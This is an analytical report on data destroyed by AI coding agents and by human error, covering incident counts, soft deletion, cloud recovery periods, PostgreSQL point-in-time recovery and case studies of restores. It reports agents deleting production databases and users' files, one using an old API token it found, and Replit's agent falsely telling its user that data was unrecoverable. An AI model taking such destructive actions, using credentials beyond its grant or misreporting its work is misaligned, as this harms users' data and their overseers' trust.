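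Adversa AI's table of nine cases between June 2025 and July 2026 suggests that data deleted by agents is more likely to be recovered from hosted systems than from people's own machines. Three cases involved hosted systems (Replit, Kiro and Supabase), and the owners recovered the data in all three. The other six mostly or entirely involved files on people's own machines. In four of those, the users recovered nothing. In the other two, they recovered only some files, from cloud copies or from Git, a system that stores earlier versions of code. One man lost his Mac's home folder because the agent had added two stray characters to a cleanup command. Forensic tools could not recover the files because the solid-state drive had already cleared the freed space.

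Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Adversa AI picked them from incidents that people had publicized. Its list leaves out PocketOS. antjanlaban's loss also shows that hosted data can be hard to get back. Still, hosting companies and their customers often have a copy elsewhere, while a laptop may hold the only one. A requirement that covered cloud platforms but not operating systems or the agents themselves would therefore miss many of the worst losses.

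The same list gives a reason not to rely only on approvals. Adversa AI estimates that about half of the cases happened because users had switched off safeguards. But in October 2025, Claude Code deleted every file a developer owned on his Linux system even though its permission system was on. He had approved the command, but the permission system had not detected how much the command would delete. Adversa AI sells software that blocks or pauses such commands, so it has an interest in showing that existing safeguards are inadequate, but an approval clearly cannot protect someone who doesn't know what they are approving.

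TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on September 25, 2026, describes a more recent case that is harder to assess. A developer said on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, and later deleted the post. The files seem to have been on the developer's own machine, in which case a cloud host's recovery period would not have covered them. The agent was deleting about 468 files a second, so it is unlikely that anyone could have stepped in.

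### A deletion wrongly blamed on an agent

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of an entire season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start in November. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarizes the claim by unnamed sources that the production company, Mastiff, had let an agent into the server and that nobody could restore what it deleted. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

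TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, soon denied that an agent had acted on its own. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, noted that she had not ruled out AI entirely, since she also said that most production companies use AI in their work. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 had investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. TV4 has a reason to protect itself and its supplier, but the only evidence that an agent deleted the season is anonymous, so this case should not count as a deletion by an agent.

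The incident is still relevant to recovery periods. According to Lindqvist, the main problem was that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers could cut the season again, but they lost months of editing and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. If the server had kept deleted files for a week, they could probably have restored the edit, and the same would be true if an agent had deleted it.

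| Case | What disappeared | Copies elsewhere | What came back | Would a platform recovery period have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS on Railway, April 2026 | Production volume, with its backups no longer visible | PocketOS's three-month-old backup and Railway's off-site copies | Apparently everything, after about two days | Yes, because Crane noticed within ten minutes |
| SaaStr on Replit, July 2025 | Production database | Earlier versions on Replit | The database, by rollback | Replit's existing rollback worked |
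| Antigravity, November 2025 | A photographer's whole D: drive | None known | Nothing | No, the drive was in the user's own computer |
| Supabase project, July 2026 | Contents of 22 tables | Backups and other sources | Most or all of the data | Only if it covered changes inside the database |
| Claude Code user, September 2026 | 48,218 project files | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not, if the files were on the user's computer |
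| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 (human error, according to TV4) | Finished edit of a season | Raw footage, but the backup failed | None of the edit, which the producers must redo | Yes, if it covered the production server |

### What the incident counts can show

Individual cases cannot show how common such deletions are. Cyera, which sells data-security software, has tried to count them. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, its researchers Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, safety research, the security press and forums where engineers discuss failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system had caused direct harm without any outside attacker.

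Deletion was the most common kind of real-world damage they found, with 65 of the 137 incidents in that category, ahead of outages (30), data silently corrupted by an agent (23) and financial losses (19). Most of the deletions involved coding agents working without a confirmation step. The study's other two main categories contain 59 and 22 incidents, for a total of 218 across all three. The researchers do not explain why this total differs from both 188 and 344.

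Some details are also wrong. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Crane and Railway had both said a month earlier that Railway had recovered it. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry titled *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, whose AI-generated summary lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage but leaves out the recovery. The 30 hours seem to come from Crane's post, where they refer to how long he had been waiting for an answer. Cyera's sources included OECD trackers, so a mistake in one collection can easily end up in another.

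Cyera also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells a product called Agent Guardian and the study recommends the kind of controls that such companies sell. This is a reason to be careful with the company's broader conclusions, though it doesn't make the count wrong. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera's shorter version of the study, claims that requiring approval for irreversible actions would cover most of the 65 deletions. Neither that claim nor the count shows how many of the 65 were later reversed, which is the figure that matters most for a recovery period.

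Even an accurate count would not give a rate. A rate needs the number of deletions that agents carry out altogether, including the great majority that cause no trouble, and nobody has that number. It also needs the share of harmful deletions that become public. If *k* is the number of known harmful deletions, *p* the share that become public and *D* the total number of deletions by agents, then:

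rate of harmful deletions = *k* / (*p* × *D*)

Cyera's count gives *k* = 65. If one harmful deletion in ten becomes public and agents made a million deletions in all, the rate of harmful deletions is 650 per million. If one in a hundred becomes public and agents made a billion deletions, the rate is 6.5 per million. Both sets of assumptions are invented, but the published evidence cannot rule out either.

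The same problem affects the trend. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025, then a steep rise from December. They link the rise to businesses adopting coding agents, which is plausible. But if companies used agents far more, *D* also rose, and each deletion may have been no more likely to go wrong than before. Journalists and users may also have become quicker to report these accidents.

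Cyera admits that its collection favors incidents dramatic enough to be reported. A developer who restores a deleted database in two minutes has little reason to write about it, while one who loses everything may post a long account and attract reporters. Any such collection therefore probably overstates the share of losses that are permanent, which makes recovery periods look less useful than they are. But some companies also hide serious losses, so nobody can work out the size of the error from public reports.

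Public cases also tend to involve losses that people noticed quickly. A missing production database takes a business offline, but an agent that corrupts a few hundred records may leave everything running. Cyera expects harm to shift from obvious deletion toward hidden corruption as agents become more capable. If Cyera is right, a 48-hour recovery period will often end before anyone notices the damage, and older backups will matter more.

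Surveys avoid some of the bias toward dramatic stories. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on one by the research firm EMA. The headline figure is a share of companies, so a firm where an agent once opened the wrong file counts the same as one where agents delete data every week. It does not show how many of the incidents involved deletion or how many caused any loss.

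Platforms could produce much better figures. A host with a recovery period can count how many deletions it receives, how many its customers reverse and how quickly. Publishing these numbers, even without naming customers, would help settle how long a recovery period needs to be. Distinguishing agents' deletions from those made by scripts would be harder. Railway could probably identify many agents by their use of its newer connection for AI tools, which users authorize through a browser and which relies on short-lived tokens. But if an agent used an old token it found in a file, as the one at PocketOS did, its requests would still look like a script's.

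## How soft deletion works and where it fails

Whether something can be recovered often depends on the level at which it was deleted. Developers build soft deletion for single database rows, stored files, and whole resources such as volumes or encryption keys, and protection at one level does little for losses at another. Railway, for example, could recover the volume that PocketOS lost, but not the tables that docrocket-mad lost inside a volume that was still intact.

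### Rows in a database

The usual way to soft-delete rows in a database is to add a deleted_at column to the table. The column stays empty while a row is in use. When a user deletes a row, the application writes the current time into that column and leaves the rest of the row unchanged. Every later query needs the condition "deleted_at IS NULL" to skip deleted rows.

Suppose the online shop stores its customer records this way, and an agent cleaning up old accounts deletes customer 1. Two weeks later, she signs up again with the same email address.

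| id | email | deleted_at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ana@example.com | 2026-03-02 09:15 |
| 2 | ben@example.com | (empty) |
| 3 | ana@example.com | (empty) |

The database may reject row 3. Most shops have a unique constraint on email addresses, which stops two rows from sharing one, and Uptrace's documentation for the database library Bun warns that soft-deleted rows still count. The new customer gets an error about an account she can't see. Developers can limit the constraint to rows with an empty deleted_at so that the database accepts row 3, but then the shop can't simply restore row 1, because two live accounts would have the same address. thoughtbot's *The hard truth about soft deletion* lists this conflict among the problems developers have to plan for.

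The customer's invoices sit in another table, tied to her row by a foreign key, a link that the database enforces. If someone deletes her row outright, the database can block the deletion because she still has invoices, or delete the invoices too. Writing a date into a column triggers neither response. *Auditing deletes with Ecto* (2025) quotes the programmer Brandur on the result, a "deleted" customer whose invoices are still live. If the shop later wants to delete her row permanently, it must first deal with everything that depends on that row.

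Soft deletion also fails when a query omits the condition that excludes deleted rows. An employee who forgets it in a quick report will count Ana twice, and a mailing list built the same way will include people who closed their accounts. Changelog's *Soft deletion probably isn't worth it*, which comments on an essay by Brandur, includes his warning that such queries can return data nobody is meant to see any more. Libraries can add the condition automatically, but developers sometimes need the deleted rows and have to work around it.

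With agents, the bigger weakness is that the method works only if every deletion goes through the application. Dashbit's *Soft deletes with Ecto and PostgreSQL* points out that developers who handle soft deletion in the application have to make sure themselves that nothing really deletes the rows. An agent connected directly to the database can remove a row with an ordinary DELETE command. Developers can guard against this with a trigger, a routine the database runs automatically, which copies each deleted row into a separate table. But PostgreSQL's TRUNCATE command, a natural choice for an agent asked to clear out test data, empties a whole table without setting off delete triggers. With its CASCADE option, it also empties every table that refers to the first.

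A database host can do little about any of this, because its customers design their own tables. A requirement on platforms would therefore have to apply to files or whole resources.

### Stored files

Amazon's file storage service, S3, keeps old versions of files if a customer enables versioning on the bucket that holds them. A plain delete request then destroys nothing. Instead, as AWS's *Working with delete markers* explains, S3 adds a delete marker, an empty placeholder that becomes the file's current version. A program that requests the file gets the same "not found" error as for a file that never existed, but the response's header reveals the marker.

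An operator undoes the deletion by deleting the marker. Suppose report.pdf has versions A and B, and an agent deletes the file, which adds marker C. A request to delete version C restores the report, but a request to delete version B permanently destroys its latest contents. The requests differ only in the version specified, so an agent trying to restore the file can destroy those contents by mistake.

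S3 customers can delete file versions whenever they want, according to AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*. AWS's *How S3 Versioning works* describes an optional setting that requires a second form of authentication to delete a version or change the bucket's versioning. Without it, an agent with broad permissions could suspend versioning. As AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets* explains, a plain delete would then permanently remove any file whose version ID is "null", the label S3 gives to files uploaded while versioning is off.

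Google Cloud Storage and Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Blob Storage, keep each deleted file recoverable for a set period. On both, changing that period affects only later deletions, so setting it to zero on Google Cloud does not affect files that an agent has already deleted.

Azure's soft deletion can fail when someone uploads a new file under the name of a soft-deleted one. Azure normally keeps the old contents, but if the new file is of a different technical type, such as a disk image in place of an ordinary document, Azure permanently deletes all the soft-deleted data under that name. This can happen even if nobody asked for a permanent deletion or knew the old data was there.

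Reusing a deleted file's name can also make the file harder to restore. On Azure, a customer who deletes a.txt and uploads another a.txt cannot restore the first until they delete or rename the second. Google sometimes resolves this conflict by restoring the old file and soft-deleting the newer one, which loses nothing but could surprise anyone using the newer file.

Azure's soft deletion for files does not protect them if someone deletes the container that holds them. Recovering a deleted container requires a separate setting, which Microsoft (2021) enabled, with a seven-day recovery period, for storage accounts created on its website. Neither setting helps if someone deletes the entire storage account.

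If a customer restores a deleted Google bucket through the API or the command line, it comes back without its files, which the customer must restore separately. The website can restore both at once. An agent that restored a bucket and found it empty might well report that the data was gone, as Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin.

### Whole resources

For larger resources, platforms often schedule the deletion. They disable the resource immediately and destroy it on a set date. KMS, the AWS service that stores encryption keys, requires this because data encrypted with a key becomes unreadable once the key is destroyed. The waiting period is 7 to 30 days, with a default of 30, and customers can cancel the deletion during that time.

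Blocking use during the wait also tests whether anyone still needs the key. If a program tries to use it and fails, somebody may notice in time, and AWS suggests setting an alarm for such attempts. But the test can miss this need in many AWS services, because they use the main key only to unlock a second key, which they then use to read the data. They may keep working after someone schedules the main key for deletion and fail only when they next need it, possibly after the waiting period has ended. Some kinds of key also have a public half that outsiders can download and keep using to encrypt messages, with no warning that nobody will be able to read them.

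#### Railway's deletion process

Railway introduced its 48-hour period for whole projects in March 2025. Railway's *Changelog #0230* says that customers kept asking staff to restore projects they had deleted by mistake, and that the staff sometimes couldn't. The company later extended the delay to volumes. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, published simplified code for that version, so outsiders can follow what happens when a user deletes a volume on the dashboard:

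1. Railway checks that the user may access the environment. For a destructive change, the user must also be an administrator and pass two-factor authentication if they have set it up.
2. Railway starts a background process that can survive crashes and restarts, and records who made the request and which set of changes it belongs to.
3. The process marks the volume with a deletion date 48 hours ahead.
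4. It emails the administrators so that they can step in.
5. It waits for a cancel signal or for the 48 hours to run out.
6. If someone cancels, it clears the date and restores the volume.
7. Otherwise, it detaches the volume from the services that use it, has the host machine destroy the data, and tidies up Railway's own records.

If the process fails partway, it clears the deletion date and reports the error. An early fault therefore leaves the customer with a volume they meant to delete, which is annoying but safe.

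Before the wait starts, Railway's code checks for an instruction to delay the deletion, the user's identity and the ID of the set of changes. If any of these is missing, Railway destroys the volume at once. Abdelwahab says this lets the system handle direct cleanup as well as delayed deletion, and a host does need a way to remove its own temporary volumes. But if a programmer forgets to pass along any of the three, the deletion is permanent. It would be safer to refuse or delay an incomplete request.

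This may be why Railway's API skipped the delay, because a request sent directly to the API does not come from a set of changes on the dashboard. The published code doesn't show whether this is the reason.

In the last step, after destroying the data, Railway can keep the volume's database record and mark it with the time of deletion. An auditor who found that record might mistake this for soft deletion and think the volume was recoverable, when only its name and history remained.

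### What the main products do by default

Vendors' rules for soft deletion differ widely, even within one company. The table adds two developer services, GitHub and Roboflow. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, and its *Restoring a deleted repository* explains how to get one back. Roboflow hosts data and models for computer vision, and its *Trash* describes where deleted projects go.

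| Product | Recovery period | On by default? | Can customers switch it off? | Who can delete permanently before it ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Storage | 7 days, adjustable up to 90 | Yes | Yes | Nobody can delete a single file early, but files in a deleted project are unrecoverable |
| Azure Blob Storage | 1 to 365 days, often 7 | On the website, but not with Microsoft's command-line tools | Yes, for later deletions | Anyone who can delete the whole storage account |
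| Azure Key Vault | 90 days, or as few as 7 if chosen at creation | Yes | No | The subscription's owner or a user with a special role, unless the customer has blocked early deletion |
| Amazon S3 with versioning | No fixed end | No | Yes, by suspending versioning | Anyone with permission to delete versions |
| AWS KMS | 30 days, or as few as 7 | Yes | No | Nobody |
| GitHub repositories | 90 days | Yes | GitHub describes no such option | GitHub describes no such option |
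| Roboflow | 30 days | Yes | Roboflow describes no such option | Users with permission, on the website only |

The Azure Blob row matters most for agents. Microsoft turns soft deletion on when someone creates a storage account on its website, but not when they use PowerShell or Azure's command-line tool, which agents would normally use. An agent that later deletes the wrong file may therefore have set up the account without protection. Railway has closed a similar gap for deleting volumes, but Azure's gap arises when the account is created, perhaps months before anything goes wrong.

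Encryption keys get the strictest treatment, probably because losing a key can also mean losing the data it encrypts. Trend Micro, a security company, says that Microsoft turned on soft deletion for every key vault in February 2025 and no longer lets customers opt out. Two of the largest cloud companies therefore already impose a recovery period on all customers of a particular service, although no law specifically requires one.

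The GitHub row leaves out an exception. An owner cannot restore a deleted repository without asking GitHub's support staff if other people's linked copies of it, known as forks, still exist. Popular public projects tend to have many forks, so the owners of the most widely used repositories may have the least control over recovery.

Of these designs, Roboflow's seems best suited to agents. Deletions were permanent until Roboflow launched its trash in May 2026, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*. Now everything that a program deletes goes to the trash, and users can empty it only through the website. Roboflow says it left permanent deletion out of its API so that a stray script could not destroy data. The response to a delete request shows that the item is in the trash and includes the ID needed to restore it, which is close to the "undo context" that Gyawali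 and colleagues imagined. Agents also get tools for listing and restoring deleted items. Some agents can operate a web browser and could click through the website's confirmation, but an agent with only a stolen or forgotten API key could not.

### Trouble during the recovery period

A deleted resource that still exists can stop its owner from creating a new one. In the forum thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous Railway customer had deleted a service and could not reinstall it because the old volume still counted toward the customer's resource limit. Someone replied that customers cannot force a volume's deletion during the 48-hour grace period. About a year earlier, another user, ddsna, had reached a limit on the number of volumes and found a button to restore the deleted volume but none to confirm its deletion.

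Railway offered a "force delete" option when it introduced the delay for projects. Adding one for volumes would have helped both customers, but an agent might use it too, especially one trying to clear an error about resource limits. A better solution would be not to count deleted volumes toward the limit, or to allow early deletion only after a step that requires more than an API token.

Restoring a resource can be confusing as well. In July 2026, another customer accidentally deleted the volume behind a development database and tried to reconnect it to a running service (*Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*). Railway's command-line tool reported that the volume was attached, but the customer could not open any files and the dashboard did not show the volume. Detaching it also appeared to succeed but changed nothing. Railway's support bot explained that a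 deleted volume is frozen and is restored through a link emailed to the workspace's administrators. By then the customer had given up on the data.

AWS also freezes deleted volumes in its Recycle Bin, leaving them unusable until someone restores them, according to its *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin*. But AWS customers can restore them with a command. Railway's customer had to know about an email, and the tool's success messages were misleading.

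In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a similar message misled a customer, meirelon, who deleted a leftover volume, saw the word "deleted", and then found the volume still on the list. They tried other routes, making five attempts in all, and filed a detailed bug report before the support bot explained that the first attempt had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period. meirelon suggested that the message mention the wait. The volume was also missing from the dashboard, because the dashboard shows volumes next to the services that use them and this one no longer had a service.

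Repeating the command did no harm here. But an agent that concluded it couldn't delete the volume might try something broader, such as deleting the project that contains it. Requiring platforms only to store deleted data would not solve these problems. Platforms would also need to tell the caller, in the response to the command, that the data is recoverable, until when, and how to restore it.

### Losses without a delete request

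Platforms usually apply soft deletion when they receive a request to delete something. Many other requests also destroy data, and they often bypass soft deletion.

Railway lets customers wipe a volume, which empties it but leaves it in place. Railway now delays the deletion of backups when someone deletes a volume, but in December 2026 its *Backups* page still carried the warning Crane had quoted, that wiping a volume destroys all its backups. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create reported in *Production Data Loss* having replaced a volume that held production data. According to the reply, an emailed link would restore the old volume within 48 hours if the customer had deleted it, but there was "no path forward" if they had wiped it, even though wiping sounds milder.

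A platform that supplies only the disk may not be able to tell that data has disappeared, because a command that empties a table looks like any other series of writes. In September 2026, pernorrgren reported in *Volume data loss* that the main tables of a live course website were empty. The support bot replied that the volume was healthy and held about 1 GB, so the loss must have happened inside the database. The customer had never set up backups, and Railway, the host, had nothing to restore.

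According to Azure's documentation, when a program uploads a new version of an ordinary file, Azure saves the old one as a soft-deleted snapshot. But virtual machines that use Azure's older, unmanaged disks write to them in small blocks called pages, and Azure does not save what those writes replace. Saving it would quickly become impractical, because a database that rewrote one 8 KB page 100 times a second would produce about 69 GB of old copies a day. The old contents are also permanently lost when someone replaces a whole file in Azure's archive tier, which is meant for rarely opened data.

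Changes to settings often leave no earlier version either. Azure does not keep the old values when someone changes a file's properties, and S3 does not create a new version when someone changes a file's tags. Losing a label is usually minor, but some settings control whether the data survives. In Azure accounts that organize files in true folders, a program can give a file an expiry date, and Azure deletes the file on that date without keeping a soft-deleted copy. An agent could destroy files by changing a setting, without ever sending a delete request. Google's comparable feature is safer because files that its automatic cleanup rules delete still go through soft deletion.

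Restoring deleted data can also leave out its access settings. GitHub restores a repository without its team permissions. Google Cloud cannot restore the access rules on a managed folder, and customers may have to recreate them before they have permission to restore the files inside. When a customer recovers a deleted key vault, Microsoft does not restore the role assignments that determined who could use it. The keys are intact, but a shop's website that relies on them may stay down until someone works out which programs had access and grants it again.

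## How point-in-time recovery works and how restores have gone

Point-in-time recovery can help when a command empties a table inside a running database, where soft deletion can't. PostgreSQL has offered it since 2005, according to interdb.jp's *Online Backup and Point-In-Time Recovery (PITR)*. It depends on several steps that people have to set up in advance, and in published accounts of real restores, one of them is often missing.

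### Rebuilding a database from its log

PostgreSQL keeps its write-ahead log mainly to survive crashes. After a power cut, it replays the latest entries to bring its data files up to date. This requires only the newest part of the log, so PostgreSQL normally reuses the older log files. Point-in-time recovery needs the older files too, so an administrator has to set up archiving, which makes PostgreSQL copy each log file elsewhere before reusing it.

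Each log file normally holds 16 MB. When one is full, PostgreSQL runs a copy command that the administrator has chosen. If the command reports a failure, PostgreSQL keeps the file and tries again later. If it reports success, PostgreSQL deletes or reuses the original without checking the copy. A command that reports success after a failed copy therefore leaves a gap in the archive, and an operator can't replay the log past it.

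A quiet database may take hours to fill a 16 MB file, and until then its latest changes exist only on the server. Administrators can set a time limit after which PostgreSQL archives the current file even if it isn't full. A limit of a minute or so is reasonable, according to PostgreSQL's manual. A part-filled file still takes up 16 MB, so a one-minute limit can produce about 23 GB of files a day, before compression, even if only a few rows change each minute.

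The operator also needs a base backup, a copy of all the database's files. PostgreSQL can make one while the database is in use, so the files it copies first may be older than those it copies last. Replaying the log corrects this by bringing every file to the same moment, as long as the archive covers all the time since the backup began.

To restore the database, an operator then:

1. stops the server and saves any log files that PostgreSQL has not yet archived, along with the damaged data if there is room
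2. replaces the data files with those from the base backup
3. puts the saved log files back
4. tells PostgreSQL where to find the archive and when to stop replaying
5. starts the server, which replays the log up to that point
6. checks the data before letting users back in.

The stopping point can be a time, a transaction number or a named restore point, a label added to the log beforehand. According to the manual, no tool can accurately identify the right transaction number. An operator may not know the exact time either, only that some orders vanished around two o'clock. Software that runs an agent could add a restore point before each risky command, so the operator would know exactly where to stop. PostgreSQL keeps transactions that were complete at the stopping point and discards any still in progress, as Pigsty's *How PITR Works* explains, so the restored database never contains half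 a transaction.

An operator who restores a database to the wrong moment can try again. After each recovery, PostgreSQL starts a new timeline, a numbered branch of the database's history, and puts that number in the names of its new log files so that they don't overwrite the old ones. In the manual's example, someone drops an important table at 5:15 p.m. on Tuesday, notices at noon on Wednesday and restores the database to 5:14 p.m. on Tuesday. If they later decide that Wednesday morning would have been better, they can still restore to that point. An agent that chooses the wrong moment therefore does no lasting harm unless it also deletes the archive.

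### How much is lost and how long it takes

Suppose a large online shop has a 2 TB database. At 14:07:09 an agent deletes the database and the server it runs on. The archive contains the log only up to 14:05:00, so the shop loses everything written after that:

data lost = 14:07:09 − 14:05:00 = 2 minutes 9 seconds

If the agent had only emptied some tables, the server would still hold the last two minutes of the log. The operator could save those log files, replay the log up to just before 14:07:09, and lose nothing written before the deletion.

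The recovery time depends mainly on how much data the operator has to copy and replay. If *B* is the size of the base backup, *r* the speed of copying it back, *L* the amount of log and *p* the speed of replaying it, then:

recovery time = *B*/*r* + *L*/*p*

At 200 MB/s, copying 2 TB takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. Replaying 60 GB of log at 50 MB/s takes another 20 minutes. If someone starts the restore at 14:30, the database will be ready at about 17:37, not counting time for any checks.

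An older base backup means more log to replay. If the shop produces 60 GB of log a day and its base backup is a week old, replay takes 2 hours 20 minutes instead of 20 minutes. Since 2024, PostgreSQL has supported incremental backups, which save only what has changed since an earlier backup. Administrators can make these more often than full backups, but restoring from one also requires all the earlier backups it builds on, according to PostgreSQL's manual.

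### Snapshots and branches

In this example, copying data takes nearly all of the three hours. A copy-on-write snapshot avoids most of that work. The storage system copies almost no data when it takes the snapshot and records which blocks make up the database at that moment. If the database later changes a block, the system keeps the old version. A snapshot of 2 TB can therefore take seconds, and a restore on the same storage can be almost as quick because the old blocks are already there.

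A database branch uses the same idea to make an editable copy. It starts with the original's blocks and stores only its own changes. The database service Neon works this way. An operator could open a branch showing the shop's data at 14:07:08 and look for missing rows while the shop stays open. An agent could also work on a branch, where a mistaken deletion would not affect the production data.

*What happens when you delete everything?* (Qualls, 2026) describes a software founder who wiped a demonstration 30 minutes before presenting it on stage and had everything back three minutes after pressing a button. Qualls is a marketing director at Upsun, the company that hosted the demonstration, and a demonstration has no customers placing orders during the restore. But the story shows how quick a restore can be when the platform is set up for it.

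Copy-on-write snapshots share most of their blocks with the original, so losing the underlying storage destroys both. Upsun stores its backups separately from customers' environments for this reason, and copies them to several data centers. When a customer deletes a whole project, Upsun also takes a final backup and keeps it for seven days to six months.

### When nobody notices for hours

Suppose instead that the agent deletes only the shop's product reviews at 14:07:09, and nobody notices until 10:00 the next morning. The shop keeps taking 300 orders an hour in the meantime. Rolling the whole database back to 14:07:08 would restore the reviews but discard about 6,000 orders.

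PostgreSQL's method can only restore a whole database server, not a single table. The operator therefore builds a second copy of the database on another machine, stops the replay at 14:07:08 and copies the reviews from the second database into the live one. This takes at least as long as an ordinary restore, but the shop can stay open. Copying the data back is harder if people have changed related data in the meantime, for example if a deleted customer has signed up again.

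Linear, which makes project-planning software, had to merge five hours of its customers' work in January 2024. *Post mortem on Linear incident from Jan 24th, 2024* (Lallo, 2024) describes how a developer tried to empty a new table that no customer was using yet. The command included CASCADE, so it also emptied the linked tables, which held comments, notifications and document text. Users' devices had their own copies of the data, which hid the damage for about half an hour.

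Linear took its service offline at 09:56 and restored a backup from 04:47, which brought the service back within an hour but discarded everything customers had done since the backup. Linear keeps its own log of every change its users make, so engineers wrote a script to replay those changes, did a trial run for each customer's workspace and investigated the conflicts. They recovered more than 99% of the data within 36 hours of the start of the incident. They couldn't reapply 4,136 changes. Some of these would have overwritten newer text, and others applied to items that no longer existed. The engineers also left out user accounts created during those five hours because they couldn't link the accounts to logins.

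Linear had point-in-time recovery and could have returned to 07:01, just before the faulty command, leaving under three hours of work to merge. But the engineers had never tested it or built tools for using it quickly, so they did not consider it. Linear could at least replay its customers' work from a separate log, which most companies do not keep.

A late restore is much easier when little has changed since the deletion. On the Thursday before Easter, someone at the UK's Ministry of Justice ran a faulty cleanup script that removed far more of a data catalog than intended. The ministry's *Incident reports* (2025) show that staff noticed the following Tuesday and restored a snapshot about two and a half hours later. They did not need to merge anything, because the catalog's data came from other systems and had stopped updating after the deletion. A 48-hour recovery period from that Thursday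 would have ended on Saturday, three days before anyone noticed.

### How real restores have gone

People made the mistakes at Linear and the ministry and caused the outages below. These cases are still relevant to agents because restoring a backup works the same way whether a person or an agent gave the command.

An engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally wiped the main database's files while repairing a standby database (GitLab, *Postmortem of database outage of January 31*, 2017). Atlassian (2022), which makes the project tracker Jira, meant to use a script to remove an old app from its customers' sites. The people running the script received the IDs of the sites instead of the app, and it deleted 883 entire sites in 23 minutes.

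Google deleted a group of systems belonging to the Australian pension fund UniSuper in May 2024. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google's staff had left one setting blank when they created the systems a year earlier, so the software set them to be deleted automatically after one year. UniSuper's online services were unavailable for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*, while TechSpot reports full restoration 13 days after the outage began.

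The most recent case is from August 2026. Staff at Nottingham University Hospitals forgot to change a setting in a script while copying a radiotherapy database, and the script overwrote a database of old maternity records (Heaton, 2026, *The backup that saved the data and lost the evidence*).

| Case | Copies | What worked | Time to recover | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, 2017 | A standby database, snapshots for testing, and daily exports that had been failing | A snapshot from about six hours earlier | About 18 hours | Over six hours of changes, including some 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts |
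| Atlassian, 2022 | Standby databases and 30 days of backups | The backups | From three days to two weeks, depending on the customer | At most five minutes of changes |
| Linear, 2024 | Daily backups, point-in-time recovery and a log of users' changes | A daily backup and the users' log | One hour offline, then two days of merging | 4,136 changes |
| UniSuper, 2024 | A duplicate in a second location, and separate backups | The separate backups | Nine days for online services, 13 for everything | No figure published |
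| Ministry of Justice, 2025 | Database snapshots | A snapshot from before the deletion | About 2.5 hours after discovery | None reported |
| Nottingham hospitals, 2026 | A backup of the clinical records | The backup, for clinical data | No figure published | Part of an 11-year history of who viewed the records |

These cases can't show how often restores succeed, because all six organizations got most of their data back and were willing to discuss it, while a company that lost everything might close without publishing an account. The cases do show that a good recovery point doesn't guarantee a good recovery time. Some Atlassian customers lost almost nothing but waited two weeks, while GitLab was running again the next day but lost more than six hours of its users' changes. A rule that only required platforms to keep deleted data would not have sped up Atlassian's restore.

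#### Backups that nobody had tested

When GitLab's engineers looked for their daily exports, the storage folder was empty. The export tool was made for an older version of PostgreSQL than GitLab was running, so it stopped with an error every time. It sent warnings by email, but the mail server rejected them because they lacked the right authentication. GitLab had never made anyone responsible for testing the backups.

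GitLab did not archive its log either. The standby database had fallen behind, and the main server had already discarded the log files that the standby needed to catch up. Engineers had to rebuild the standby by hand, and one of them wiped the wrong server. With an archive, GitLab might have avoided the accident as well as most of the data loss.

GitLab restored its data from a snapshot that existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for a test that afternoon. Otherwise, the latest snapshot would have been almost 24 hours old. Copying the data took 18 hours because the snapshot was on cheap disks limited to about 60 megabits a second. At the 200 megabytes a second of the earlier example, the same copy would have taken about 40 minutes.

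GitLab decided afterward to focus on recovery and on showing engineers more clearly which server they were using, rather than on blocking dangerous commands. It reasoned that a safer delete command would not prevent data loss from disk corruption or the many other possible causes.

A backup system that normally works can still have a bad copy. When Schedules Direct, which supplies television listings, lost its main database in December 2025, the newest snapshot was unavailable. Schedules Direct's *2025-12-30 major DB failure* (2025) reports that the previous snapshot worked and restored the data to a point within two hours of the failure. A platform that kept only its newest snapshot could have met a simple requirement to have a backup and still had nothing to restore.

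Safeguards that are useful at other times can also slow restores. Ministry of Justice staff had to get approval to turn off deletion protection before they could replace the damaged database. They think a clearer written procedure could cut the next restore to about two hours.

#### Copies that disappeared with the original

A standby database protects against a broken machine, but it usually copies a mistaken deletion within moments. UniSuper had duplicated its systems in two locations, but the deletion of its subscription removed both, according to its joint statement with Google (UniSuper, 2024). In an agent incident in February 2026, the automated snapshots also disappeared along with the database. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata) describes how the owner paid for faster support from AWS, whose staff helped restore the data in about 24 hours.

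Accounts differ on which backups made UniSuper's recovery possible. The joint statement credits backups with another provider. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) concludes that without them the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google. But Google's later and more detailed account says that backups in its own file storage, in the same region, also survived and were instrumental in the recovery. In both accounts, the useful copies were outside the systems that Google deleted.

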